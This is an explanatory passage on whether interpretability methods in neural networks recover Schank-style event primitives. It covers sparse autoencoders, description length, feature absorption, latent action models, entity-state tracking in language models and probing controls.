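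The matrix W<sub>enc</sub> has one row for each latent. The encoder multiplies the activation by each row and adds a constant, and the function σ sets low results to zero, so most latents stay inactive. Each latent also has a direction, which is a column of W<sub>dec</sub> with as many numbers as the activation. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by that latent's value and adds the results to a fixed vector, b<sub>dec</sub>. If a dictionary had one latent for possession and one for place, the decoder could represent mailing as the sum of their directions.

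Training adjusts the matrices to reduce a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the squared error of the approximation. The second, S(f), grows with the activity of the latents, and λ sets its weight. Many recent SAEs drop this penalty and keep only the *k* largest latent values, a design called TopK. A dictionary can have far more latents than the activation has numbers. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has activations of 768 numbers, and Leask and colleagues trained dictionaries for it with up to 98,304 latents.

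### Counting bits instead of active latents

Researchers use sparsity as a stand-in for interpretability, but taken to the limit it gives an absurd result. A dictionary with a separate entry for every possible input would need only one active latent at a time, and it would explain nothing. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed judging SAEs by description length instead. Suppose someone wants to send activations to a friend who already has the decoder. For each active latent, the sender must specify which of the *D* latents it is, which takes log<sub>2</sub> D bits, and its value, which takes *B* bits. With L<sub>0</sub> active latents, the description length (DL) has an approximate upper bound:

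DL ≲ L<sub>0</sub>(B + log<sub>2</sub> D)

The true figure can be lower because frequent latents can have shorter codes. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared three ways of sending a GPT-2 activation, using seven bits per value.

| What the sender transmits | Values per token | Dictionary size | Bits per token, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents of a typical SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| The activation itself | 768 | none | 5,376 |
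| One entry for each possible 128-token input | 1 | 50,257<sup>128</sup> | 13,993 |

The last figure seems to be a mistake. It is the product of the 7 bits for the value and the 1,999 bits for the choice of entry, but the bound adds them, which gives about 2,006. The SAE still has the shortest code, but the comparison favours it because it explains only 93 per cent of the variance, while the other two codes are exact.

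The comparison also omits the size of the dictionary, which in the last case would be impossibly large. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that the decoder's description length is fixed, so it becomes negligible as the data grow. This is reasonable for dictionaries of ordinary size, but it drops the half of the MDL principle that counts the description length of the codebook. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a similar term, a penalty for each dictionary entry that the code uses at least once. This is closer to Balogh's penalty for storing an operator.

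Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their criterion on images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of various sizes, all with the same reconstruction error, and calculated each one's description length. Wide dictionaries with few active latents learned entries that looked like whole digits from the training set. Narrow dictionaries with many active latents learned small fragments. A dictionary between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its entries looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

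The result is encouraging because pen strokes make up digits in roughly the way Schank wanted primitives to make up events. However, the images were small and the strokes plainly visible, and the criterion only selected among SAEs already trained in the usual way.

### When "mail" gets a unit of its own

A dictionary can represent mailing with a latent for possession and a latent for place, or it can have a latent for mailing itself. Ayonrinde and colleagues analyse this choice with a model of two features, each of which is present or absent. One dictionary has a latent for each feature. The other has three latents that are never active together, one for each feature alone and one for the combination. If a latent is active with probability *p*, the average cost of sending whether it is active is its entropy:

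H(p) = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

Suppose possession changes in 20 per cent of events and something changes place in 20 per cent. Two separate latents take 2 × H(0.20), or 1.44 bits per event, however often the changes coincide. If they coincide in 4 per cent of events, as they would by chance, the three exclusive latents (possession only, place only and both) have probabilities of 16, 16 and 4 per cent and take 1.51 bits. If they coincide in 15 per cent, the probabilities are 5, 5 and 15 per cent and the total falls to 1.18 bits.

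| Events with both changes | Two latents: bits | Three latents: bits | Two latents: average active | Three latents: average active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.44 | 1.51 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 15% | 1.44 | 1.18 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

By description length, the primitives should stay separate in the first case, and "mail" should have its own latent in the second. The two dictionaries have the same description length when about 8.7 per cent of events involve both changes. Sparsity instead favors the dictionary with three latents if any events involve both changes, because fewer of its latents are then active on average.

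Compression would favour a "mail" latent for a parcel company's records, where most things that change hands also travel, but not for a collection of property deeds, where houses change hands and stay where they are. The meaning of "mail" is the same for both corpora. Schank would have rejected it as a primitive for either one, because it supports no inference that ATRANS and PTRANS don't already supply.

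Adding the "mail" latent also changes what the other two represent. When the overlap is 15 per cent, the possession latent is active only for transfers without a change of place, which make up a quarter of all transfers. A researcher looking for a single latent that matches ATRANS would find that the possession latent misses the other three-quarters.

Compounds are even more likely in real text. The example treats each activation as a whole event, but an SAE processes one token at a time, and few tokens in ordinary text concern a transfer. If each kind of change occurs at 2 per cent of tokens, the same formulas give a break-even overlap of about 0.1 per cent of tokens. A "mail" latent is then worthwhile once roughly one transfer in twenty involves a change of place, compared with more than two in five in the example.

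Storing the extra direction hardly changes this. For GPT-2 small, the direction takes 768 numbers, or 6,144 bits at eight bits each. In the 15 per cent case, the saving of 0.26 bits per event offsets that after about 24,000 events, and Leask and colleagues trained their SAEs on 300 million tokens.

The result depends on giving each latent a separate code. Ayonrinde and colleagues require this so that people can understand each latent without considering the others. A joint code that exploited the correlation would need about 1.15 bits with either dictionary at an overlap of 15 per cent, so description length would give no reason to prefer one set of units to the other.

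If two features always occur together, the data cannot separate them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate such features without further assumptions. Buying may be an example, because a corpus of shop receipts would never show the ATRANS of money without the ATRANS of goods.

### Splitting and absorption

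Ordinary SAE training limits the number of active latents rather than the number of bits, so it favours compounds and specialised latents more strongly than the calculation above does. Researchers have observed two consequences, feature splitting and feature absorption.

In feature splitting, a latent from a small dictionary is replaced by several more specific ones in a larger dictionary. For example, a latent for mathematical text may split into latents for algebra and geometry. Large dictionaries also combine features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can represent them with six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can have nine latents, one for each combination, so that only one is active at a time. A "mail" latent would be the same kind of compound.

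Leask and colleagues looked for such compounds in GPT-2 by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first SAE's latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries for 49,152 latents, and rebuilt each latent's direction from about four entries on average. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy and Germany, among others. Given only descriptions of a latent's entries, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time.

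If "mail" broke down into possession and place, that would be good evidence for Schank's analysis. A less tidy result seems likely, because the components in the Einstein example also included electricity and words that start with a capital E. The meta-SAE also explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a latent in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, that was active on most words starting with S but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" was active instead, and its direction contained some of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers switched off the "short" latent, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" part from the latent's direction, switching it off made no significant difference.

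Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a toy model with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, as the word "short" always comes with the feature "starts with S", the latent for the general feature stopped responding whenever the specific feature was present. The specific feature's latent then represented both directions, so the SAE was just as accurate with one fewer active latent. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this set-up, and found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

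Event categories form this kind of hierarchy. Every sale is a transfer of possession, so a latent for "sell" could already include the transfer direction. A separate latent for transfers might then be active on "give" and "steal" but not on "sell", even if the network treats selling as a transfer. In the first-letter tests, no SAE had latents that classified words as well as a probe trained on the raw activations. The lack of a clean ATRANS latent would therefore be weak evidence that the network lacks the category.

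### Whether two dictionaries agree

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find a fixed set of basic units by moving latents between dictionaries of different sizes. If the set were fixed, a larger dictionary would keep the smaller one's units and add any that were missing. They compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents and found 657 in the larger one with no close counterpart in the smaller. Adding such latents to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstructions, so it had been missing information. Other latents in the larger SAE were finer versions or combinations of those in the smaller. The researchers concluded that no single size gives a complete set of indivisible units and that the choice of size should depend on the task.

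Even at a fixed size, the units an SAE learns depend on the random numbers that set its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions score 1). For Pythia 160M, a small research model, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 latents. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 latents, they shared 30 per cent.

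Many of the unshared latents were interpretable, so a clear ATRANS latent in one SAE might have no counterpart in another. The share of latents that appeared in only one dictionary fell slowly as more SAEs were trained, and was still about 35 per cent with nine seeds. SAEs that use a sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries with such a penalty had found over 90 per cent agreement.

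Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more hopeful results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most latents reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The stable ones accounted for most of the reconstruction and prediction, and their automatically generated descriptions more often involved phrases and broad groups of meanings. The unstable ones tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. A latent for a whole class of events therefore seems more likely to be stable, though this is a guess.

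Although the unstable latents did not recur individually, together they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. Latents for events could behave similarly. One run might divide a region into possession and place, as Schank did, and another might divide the same region into change in general and the field in which it occurs, as Jackendoff did. The dictionaries would then seem to disagree if compared one latent at a time, but comparing the regions would show their common structure.

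A unit can also be a small block of directions that are active together, as in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026). For the vision model DINOv3, blocks described activations in fewer bits than single directions did at equal distortion, and blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. If language models represent events in a similar way, a search that compares each latent with one primitive may miss units that span several directions.

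### Dictionaries with a hierarchy

An obvious response to absorption is to let general and specific latents be active together. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that this can shorten the description if the code sends the specific latent only when the general one is active. Suppose 20 per cent of events are transfers of possession and a quarter of these are sales. Separate latents for sales and for all other transfers take H(0.05) + H(0.15), or 0.90 bits. A general latent for transfers, with a latent for sales sent only when there is a transfer, takes H(0.20) + 0.20 × H(0.25), or 0.88 bits. The hierarchical code is slightly shorter, but a plain sparsity penalty would favour the separate latents because the hierarchy makes two latents active for each sale.

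A Matryoshka SAE, named after nested Russian dolls, is trained to encourage such a hierarchy. The first block of latents is trained to reconstruct the activation on its own, and so is each larger block that contains it. This favors general features in the early latents. In a toy model in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the general latents stayed active whichever specific feature was present, whereas in an ordinary SAE the specific latents absorbed them.

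*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds the hierarchy into the SAE. Each top-level latent has its own dictionary of 16 or 64 sublatents. At most one sublatent in each dictionary can be active at a time, and only when its parent is active. The loss adds the error of the full reconstruction to the error of a reconstruction from the top-level latents alone, which has a tenth of the weight. Trained on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B, this design reconstructed activations more accurately than an ordinary TopK SAE.

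One of its parent latents comes close to representing a class of events. It is active on text about marriage and has sublatents for divorce, engagement and marriage. The examples that activate these sublatents most strongly include people marrying and divorcing, but also an engagement ring, the opera *The Marriage of Figaro*, a place called Bridal Falls and a proposed tie-up involving the software company Oracle. The latent groups text by topic, so it puts marriage and divorce together even though one undoes the other. A hierarchy of this kind might well put "sell" under commerce, next to "price" and "shop", rather than under transfer of possession, next to "steal".

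A strict tree has a further problem with "mail", which would need one sublatent under possession and another under place.

### Dictionaries that take account of time

Standard SAEs treat each token separately, but an event extends over a sentence or more. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) reserves a fifth of the dictionary for high-level latents and adds a loss term that encourages them to have similar values on neighbouring tokens and different values on tokens from other texts. Probes identified the subject of exam questions more accurately from the resulting latents than from those of other SAEs, with little or no loss of grammatical information. The latents of a Matryoshka SAE grouped tokens strongly by part of speech and only weakly by subject.

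The added term favours whatever stays the same across a passage, so it suits topics better than events, which are changes. In a story about a letter, "the postal service" would satisfy the objective better than the moment Mary receives the letter.

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) handles change explicitly by splitting each activation into a part predictable from the preceding text and a part that is new. Only the new part has to be sparse. The paper tests this method on 50 synthetic stories with clear boundaries between events. The predictable part was much more similar for two tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events. Standard SAEs showed little such similarity and mostly grouped tokens by word, for example putting together instances of "and" from all over a story.

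This is evidence that activations in a language model follow the division of a story into events, but it provides little evidence about types of event. If John gives Mary a book on the first page and Mary gives Tom a coat on the third, the method can mark each as a separate episode without representing them as the same kind of episode. Event primitives require grouping episodes by kind.

### Neural chunking

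In *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) look for recurring patterns across many units. They call these patterns chunks, by analogy with the way people group sensory input into familiar wholes. They propose three methods, for different sizes of network and for data with and without labels.

The method for small networks resembles Balogh's procedure most closely. It sorts the values of each network unit into clusters and writes every activation as a string of cluster numbers. Then it repeatedly merges adjacent strings that often occur together, as byte-pair encoding does with text. Wu and colleagues applied it to small networks trained to predict letters in artificial sequences, and it recovered patterns such as a recurring ABCD. Compression works on neural activity here, but the recovered units are sequences of letters.

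For large models, the researchers average the activations wherever a known concept occurs and keep the units that vary little. One test used stories in which someone goes to a place that sells food, buys something, eats it and reacts. This is almost one of Schank's scripts, with an exchange of possessions followed by an INGEST. From 20 such stories and 13 others, the researchers extracted a pattern in Llama 3 8B's activations at the ends of sentences, and it distinguished new stories that fitted the schema from those that did not. Because they had labelled the stories beforehand, the result shows that the schema is decodable, but not that unsupervised compression would find it or that the model represents buying and eating as separate units.

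Wu and colleagues also copied some of these patterns into the model while it generated text. Copying in the pattern for "cheese" made the model more likely to write about cheese, and setting the relevant units to zero could keep it from using the word. The pattern therefore affected the model's behaviour, but the researchers had picked the word it stood for.

Their third method needs no labels. It learns a dictionary of 2,000 vectors by maximising the similarity of each activation to its single closest entry:

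loss = −average over activations of max<sub>k</sub> similarity(D<sub>k</sub>, x)

Wu and colleagues ran the method on Llama 3's activations for Jane Austen's *Emma*. In the early layers, the same entries tended to recur for commas and for adjectives. They interpreted the dictionary by comparing it with parts of speech. The loss makes event primitives unlikely to emerge as reusable parts, because only the closest entry counts. An activation for mailing can't combine an entry for possession with one for place, so it must match one of them or have its own entry.

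### What good reconstruction can leave out

The loss in all the SAE designs above still includes reconstruction error, which measures distance in activation space. Common features that shift the activations a long way therefore affect the loss much more than rare ones that shift them slightly, even if a rare feature is necessary for computing who has the book.

Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves that two reconstructions can have the same error and the same number of active latents but preserve different information. In the simplest case, with two dimensions, the reconstructions make errors of the same size in different dimensions, so each preserves something that the other distorts. If one dimension encoded possession and the other place, a researcher could lose either category without any change in these standard scores.

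Deshpande therefore adds a loss term that penalises differences between the predictions of linear probes fitted to the original activations and those of probes fitted to the reconstruction. By default, it weights all possible probe targets equally. On GPT-2 small, this reduced the distortion of probe predictions by 10.6 to 11.4 per cent over three pairs of runs, with essentially the same reconstruction error. In a single comparison on a Pythia model, it did not improve probes that could use only a few latents. A reconstruction can preserve a category without giving it a unit of its own.

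The method also lets a researcher declare which targets matter most. In a synthetic test, declaring a family of targets reduced the distortion for new combinations of them by about 25 per cent, with no observed loss in reconstruction. A researcher could declare Schank's categories as targets, and the SAE should then preserve more of the information about ATRANS, but the researcher would have had to supply that category first.

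## Finding operators in the changes between neural states

A sparse autoencoder describes one activation at a time, but a primitive such as PTRANS describes a change, so a network could have latents for places and owners but none for PTRANS or ATRANS. The primitives would then appear only in a comparison of two states. One way to look for them is to encode the situation before and after an event, then search for operators that turn the first code into the second.

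The simplest way to compare neural states is to subtract the state before an event from the state after it. Grouping events only by the similarity of these differences would miss ATRANS, even in an easy case. Suppose a network has one unit for each fact of ownership, such as "John has the book". When John gives Mary the book, one unit switches off and another switches on. When Tom gives Ann the coat, two other units change, so the two differences don't overlap. When Mary gives the book back, the difference is the exact negative of the first. All three events are ATRANS because they follow one rule, with slots for the giver, the object and the recipient.

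### Latplan

Asai and Fukunaga (2017), in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, built Latplan, a system that learns operators from pairs of images. Each pair shows a puzzle before and after one legal move, such as sliding a tile, with no label for the move. A network called the state autoencoder turns each image into a string of bits and rebuilds the image from them. It is trained to reduce errors in the rebuilt image and to keep the bits close to a chosen distribution.

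Comparing two such strings gives a state difference. If the code changes from 0011 to 0101, the move switched the second bit on and the third bit off. But an operator copied from one pair of strings covers only that move, so Latplan has a second network, the action autoencoder. Its encoder receives both strings and selects one label from a fixed list. Its decoder receives the label and the "before" string and predicts the "after" string. Moves with the same effect can share a label.

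In the first version, a label's effect could depend in any way on the current state, and translating such rules for standard planning programs produced files too large to manage. In a longer paper with the same main title, Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021) gave each label a fixed set of bits to switch on or off, and trained the bits and the labels together.

Joint training matters because the number of operators depends on how the states are coded. Asai and colleagues illustrate this with eight states at the corners of a cube, where each move follows an edge. If each of three bits records one coordinate, three effects cover all twelve edges, ignoring direction. Shuffling the same eight strings among the corners raises the number of effects to nine. Balogh's algorithm could not change the relations it was given, but Latplan can learn a vocabulary that makes its operators simpler.

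The output is a set of operators that an ordinary planner can use to get from a starting image to a goal image. With the best search method and the best settings for each puzzle, the final version found valid plans for 256 of 280 problems, which included sliding-tile puzzles, stacks of blocks and the warehouse game Sokoban.

Latplan's operators look little like the ones a person would write. A person can describe the 8-puzzle with four actions (slide a tile up, down, left or right), each with slots for the tile and its position. Latplan learned 1,263 actions for a version with handwritten digits, because its actions have no slots. The lack of slots would be a bigger problem for possession. Balogh's synthetic data had 24 people and 20 objects, which allow 24 × 23 × 20 = 11,040 transfers. MOVE_PROP_has covers them all, but Latplan, with one bit for each fact of ownership, would need a separate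 action for every transfer and retraining for each new object.

Some of the bits are also unreliable. The decoder can learn to ignore a bit, which may then flip at random between two nearly identical images, so the state difference includes a change that never happened. Asai and colleagues reduced the problem by training bits to stay off unless the image gave evidence for them. Latplan still did badly on a version of the Towers of Hanoi with only 256 states, possibly because the smallest disk seldom appeared near the top of the image.

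### Latent action models

Latent action models learn from video and need no discrete code for the state. They consist of two networks. An inverse model receives two successive frames, *o* and *o′*, and produces a small code *z*. A forward model receives only the earlier frame and the code, and predicts the later frame. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, write the common design as follows:

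z = inverse(o, o′)

ô′ = forward(o, z)

loss = average of ‖ô′ − o′‖²

As *Segment to Focus* (2026) explains, only the inverse model receives the later frame, so it has to compress the difference between the frames into *z*. LAPO (2023) introduced this pairing of networks. Genie, a 2024 system that generates interactive environments, uses a similar design with discrete codes. The codes can substitute for missing records of an agent's actions. A researcher trains a policy to predict them from video, then uses a small labelled dataset to translate them into real commands.

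This design could handle slots better than Latplan because the forward model takes the scene as input. One code could mean "hand over what you are holding", and the forward model could infer from the frame who is holding what. But the loss does not require a code to keep the same meaning across scenes. Zhang and colleagues show that *z* can contain an arbitrary amount of information about the earlier frame without changing the loss, so two identical handovers in different rooms could have different codes. In their simplified model, applying separate random alterations to the frames for each of the two networks removes this freedom.

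### What the codes capture

The loss also doesn't distinguish an action from anything else that changes. Zhang and colleagues analysed a linear version in which the later frame is a sum:

o′ = o + q + ε

Here *q* is the change that the agent causes and ε is every other change. They proved that when both are uncorrelated with the earlier frame, training is equivalent to principal component analysis of *q* + ε. This method finds the directions in which data vary most, so the code captures the largest changes, whether or not the agent caused them.

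They simulated an agent with eight dimensions of action and a background that also had eight dimensions. The code captured the action first when the background changes were half as large as the agent's, but captured the background first when they were twice as large. In the second case, no code size kept the background out. Sensor noise spread evenly over the frame did little harm. In a video of John handing Mary a book while a bus passes the window, a small code might therefore represent the bus.

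Routine events pose a different problem. If the forward model can predict an event from the earlier frame alone, the code can omit it. In the simulations, the code contained less information about the agent's actions when those actions were more predictable. In footage where diners always pay after eating, the payment might never appear in *z*. Schank's scripts consist of such predictable events, so a latent action model could perform worst on the transfers that people find most ordinary.

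Camera motion causes similar confusion. In video from a head-mounted camera, a turn of the wearer's head can shift a cup within the frame much as a push would. Only the push is a PTRANS of the cup, but information about either movement helps predict the next frame. *EgoLAM* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training the code to preserve measured wrist motion and giving the forward model the camera's motion separately. Its model preserved hand motion best of the eight compared.

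The comparison also shows that a classifier can identify an action's category from a code that contains almost no information about how someone performed it. From the codes of an earlier model, LAOM, a classifier identified the category of human action with 70.56 per cent accuracy, but a readout of wrist motion explained under 6 per cent of the variance. Ding and colleagues give the example of a cup that rises from a table. The upward movement is a typical result of lifting and is enough to identify the category, so the code need not record which hand lifted the cup or how the wrist rotated.

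The most effective remedies train the model with information about which changes matter. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, action labels for 1 per cent of the data were enough to make the code represent the action more than a stronger background. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) similarly reports that, in simulated control tasks with distracting scenery, LAPO did worse than simpler methods until the researchers added labels to its training. Labelled transfers might likewise produce a code for possession, but the category would then come from the labels rather than from compression. Video is also a poor source for some kinds of ATRANS, since a house looks the same before and after its sale.

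### Whether language models keep a running state

Text can report a sale directly, and a language model that updated its activations after each sentence would supply a "before" and an "after" for every event. Early evidence suggested that models do something like this. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) decoded the states of entities from activations on text about the contents of beakers and text from an adventure game. In the beaker text, the words describing a beaker, especially its colour, were the best source of information about its state, while words about other beakers gave barely better results than a baseline with no language model. In the adventure game, decoding an entity's state from mentions of a different entity was only 1 to 3 per cent worse, so the information was much less localised.

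These results show that activations contain information about states, but not that a model updates a description of the whole situation as it reads. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested whether models do this with stories about seven boxes. Each story lists what each box contains, continues with sentences such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", and ends with the incomplete sentence "Box 1 contains the".

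The researchers trained probes on the activations at the final "the". One set predicted where each object was, and for objects mentioned in the story its accuracy stayed below 30 per cent in CodeLlama 13B, a model trained largely on code (chance was about 12 per cent). Another set predicted only whether each object was in the box being asked about, and its accuracy reached nearly 90 per cent (chance was 50 per cent). The activations at the sentences about individual operations did not encode the updated contents of the affected boxes either. The model seems to collect the relevant facts in parallel once the question is clear. It did not work through the changes one by one in successive layers.

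Subtracting the activation before "Move the apple" from the one after it would not give a state difference, because neither activation contains the full state. At each sentence, the model stores something closer to a record of the event, which it uses later.

Tang and colleagues traced these notes for three operations. The model treats putting an object in a box ("Put the watch into Box 1") much as it treats the opening description ("the watch is in Box 1"). In both cases it links the object to the box and later finds the object by its position in the text, using the same parts of the activation. Removing an object leaves a mark on the object's word that makes the model less likely to name it. Moving an object combines the two, leaving a removal mark on the object's word and a sign of its presence at the new box.

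This resembles Balogh's SET and UNSET more than a single operator for PTRANS. But unlike UNSET, the removal mark has no slot for the box. It records only which object someone removed, so it suppresses that object everywhere. The original test could not reveal this because each kind of object occurred only once. The researchers wrote new stories in which the missing slot should matter, and measured how often the models wrongly left the object out.

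| Story | Question | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. | Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. | Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. | Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark repaired many of these errors, which supports the explanation. The evidence that the mark is a reusable operator is weaker. An operator in Balogh's sense would have to be the same for removing a hat and removing a pill. The probes that located the mark were trained separately for each of 700 object-box pairs, so their accuracy alone cannot show that both removals involve the same pattern.

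The result may also not hold for other models or tasks. CodeLlama and Llama 3.1 date from 2023 and 2024, and the larger one almost never made the third error. Tang and colleagues suspect that when every object is named explicitly, the model doesn't need to update a state because it can look each object up later. They contrast their result with earlier work on toy models fine-tuned to track permutations, which did combine the changes layer by layer. They also cite a study of models trained on the board game Othello, whose activations contain the state of the board. In such a model, one could look for operators in the difference between the activations before and after a move.

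### Library learning on learned states

Balogh proposes combining a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) with the wake-sleep algorithm. A JEPA, a design put forward by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, learns to predict abstract representations instead of pixels or words. These representations would serve as the world states, and the wake-sleep algorithm would search for discrete operators that turn one state into the next, so nobody would have to write the relations by hand. Balogh offers this as a direction for future work, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published an attempt.

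The most similar work is *SJEPA* (2026), which alternates between searching for symbolic equations and adjusting the learned representation to suit them. The equations it found resemble those of an oscillator and describe continuous motion, whereas a gift or a sale needs a discrete operator with participants. Latplan comes closer to this because it learns discrete states and operators together, but it has no procedure for building compound operators from simpler ones.

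Balogh's algorithm would fail to explain most moves in Latplan's blocks puzzle if it worked directly on Latplan's bits. Moving a single block changes an average of about 24 of the 100 bits in use, but Balogh's search combines at most three operators per event, and each of its seed operators changes one or two facts. The sleep phase would therefore have few solutions from which to extract anything. JEPA's states are harder still, because they are continuous and almost every number in them may change slightly.

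A longer search would not give the learned operators slots that different entities can fill. Balogh's operators can apply to any giver and any object because the triples keep entities and relations separate. A learned bit might stand for "John has the book" as a whole, or for part of several such facts. The algorithm could then group the bits that change when John gives Mary the book into an operator, but that operator would be useless when Tom gives Ann the coat. Asai and colleagues suggest representing objects separately, and the image encoder in *EgoLAM* already divides each frame into eight object slots. That would supply the entities, but the system would still have to learn that having something and being near it are different relations.

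## Decoding the type of an event from activations

A probe can predict an event category from activations that don't group that category's verbs together, as in the hypothetical network with forty verbs. Without controls, a high probe score is therefore weak evidence that the network groups those verbs.

### How a linear probe works

For a yes-or-no category such as ATRANS, a linear probe multiplies each number in the activation *x* by a weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and turns the total into a probability:

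p(ATRANS) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(w·x + b)</sup>)

A total of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, and a total of 2 gives about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant so that the probabilities match the sentences' labels as closely as possible, while the network stays fixed. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far each activation lies along it. With more than two categories, the probe has a set of weights for each and chooses the category with the highest total.

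Some researchers instead use a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with one or more layers between the activation and the label. An MLP can find categories that no single direction separates, but it can also learn more of the classification by itself.

### How a probe can score 90 per cent by memorising verbs

Suppose a researcher has 100 sentences for each of twenty verbs, ten of which are verbs of transfer. The researcher trains a probe on 80 sentences per verb and tests it on the other 20. In the first network, each verb has its own pattern and transfer verbs have nothing in common. Other words in the sentence blur the pattern, so the probe recognises the verb in only 80 per cent of the test sentences. It gets all of those right, because it has in effect learned a list of transfer verbs, and it gets half of the rest right by guessing:

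0.80 × 100% + 0.20 × 50% = 90%

The researcher then tries ten verbs that the probe has never encountered. None is on the list, so accuracy falls to 50 per cent.

In a second network, each transfer verb has its own pattern, but all transfer verbs also share a direction. In a fifth of the sentences, other words blur both the pattern and the direction. A probe again scores 90 per cent on familiar verbs, but it also scores 90 per cent on new ones.

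| Test | Verb patterns only | Verb patterns and a shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| New sentences, familiar verbs | 90% | 90% |
| The same, after giving each verb a random label | 90% | 90% |
| New verbs | 50% | 90% |

Only the last test distinguishes the two networks. Its strength depends on the number of new verbs, because a probe often gives the same label to every sentence with the same verb. With ten new verbs, a probe that guesses once per verb gets at least eight right about 5 per cent of the time, however many sentences the researcher collects.

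### Control tasks and description length

Hewitt and Liang introduced the test with random labels, which they call a control task, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Each word gets a random label and keeps it in every sentence, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising words. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

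Hewitt and Liang tried this with 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, and activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high score on the real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and hardly changed its accuracy on the real tags.

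Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. They imagine that Alice has the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In the simpler of their two methods, Alice sends a first block of labels without a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, and they repeat this with more and more data. With *K* categories and *t*<sub>1</sub> labels in the first block, the total length is:

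L = t<sub>1</sub> log<sub>2</sub> K − Σ log<sub>2</sub> p(next block of labels | its activations)

A label takes one bit to encode if the probe gives it a probability of 50 per cent, and about 0.01 bits if the probability is 99 per cent. A probe that learns a category from few examples therefore produces a short code. On the ELMo task, code length separated the real tags from the random ones far better than accuracy did.

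| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At the lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, but it needed more data to learn them. Voita and Titov use description length to measure how easily a probe can learn existing categories, while Balogh used it to choose the categories.

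Control tasks are less useful for event types than for parts of speech. A control task gives each word one random label everywhere, even though a word like *love* can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for this reason and points out that the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser. Event labels are often fixed for each verb, so a memoriser can also do well on the real task. Selectivity may then be close to zero even if the network has a shared direction for transfer, as in the second network above. If the researcher holds out verbs instead, no probe can predict their random labels better than chance, so selectivity is accuracy minus chance.

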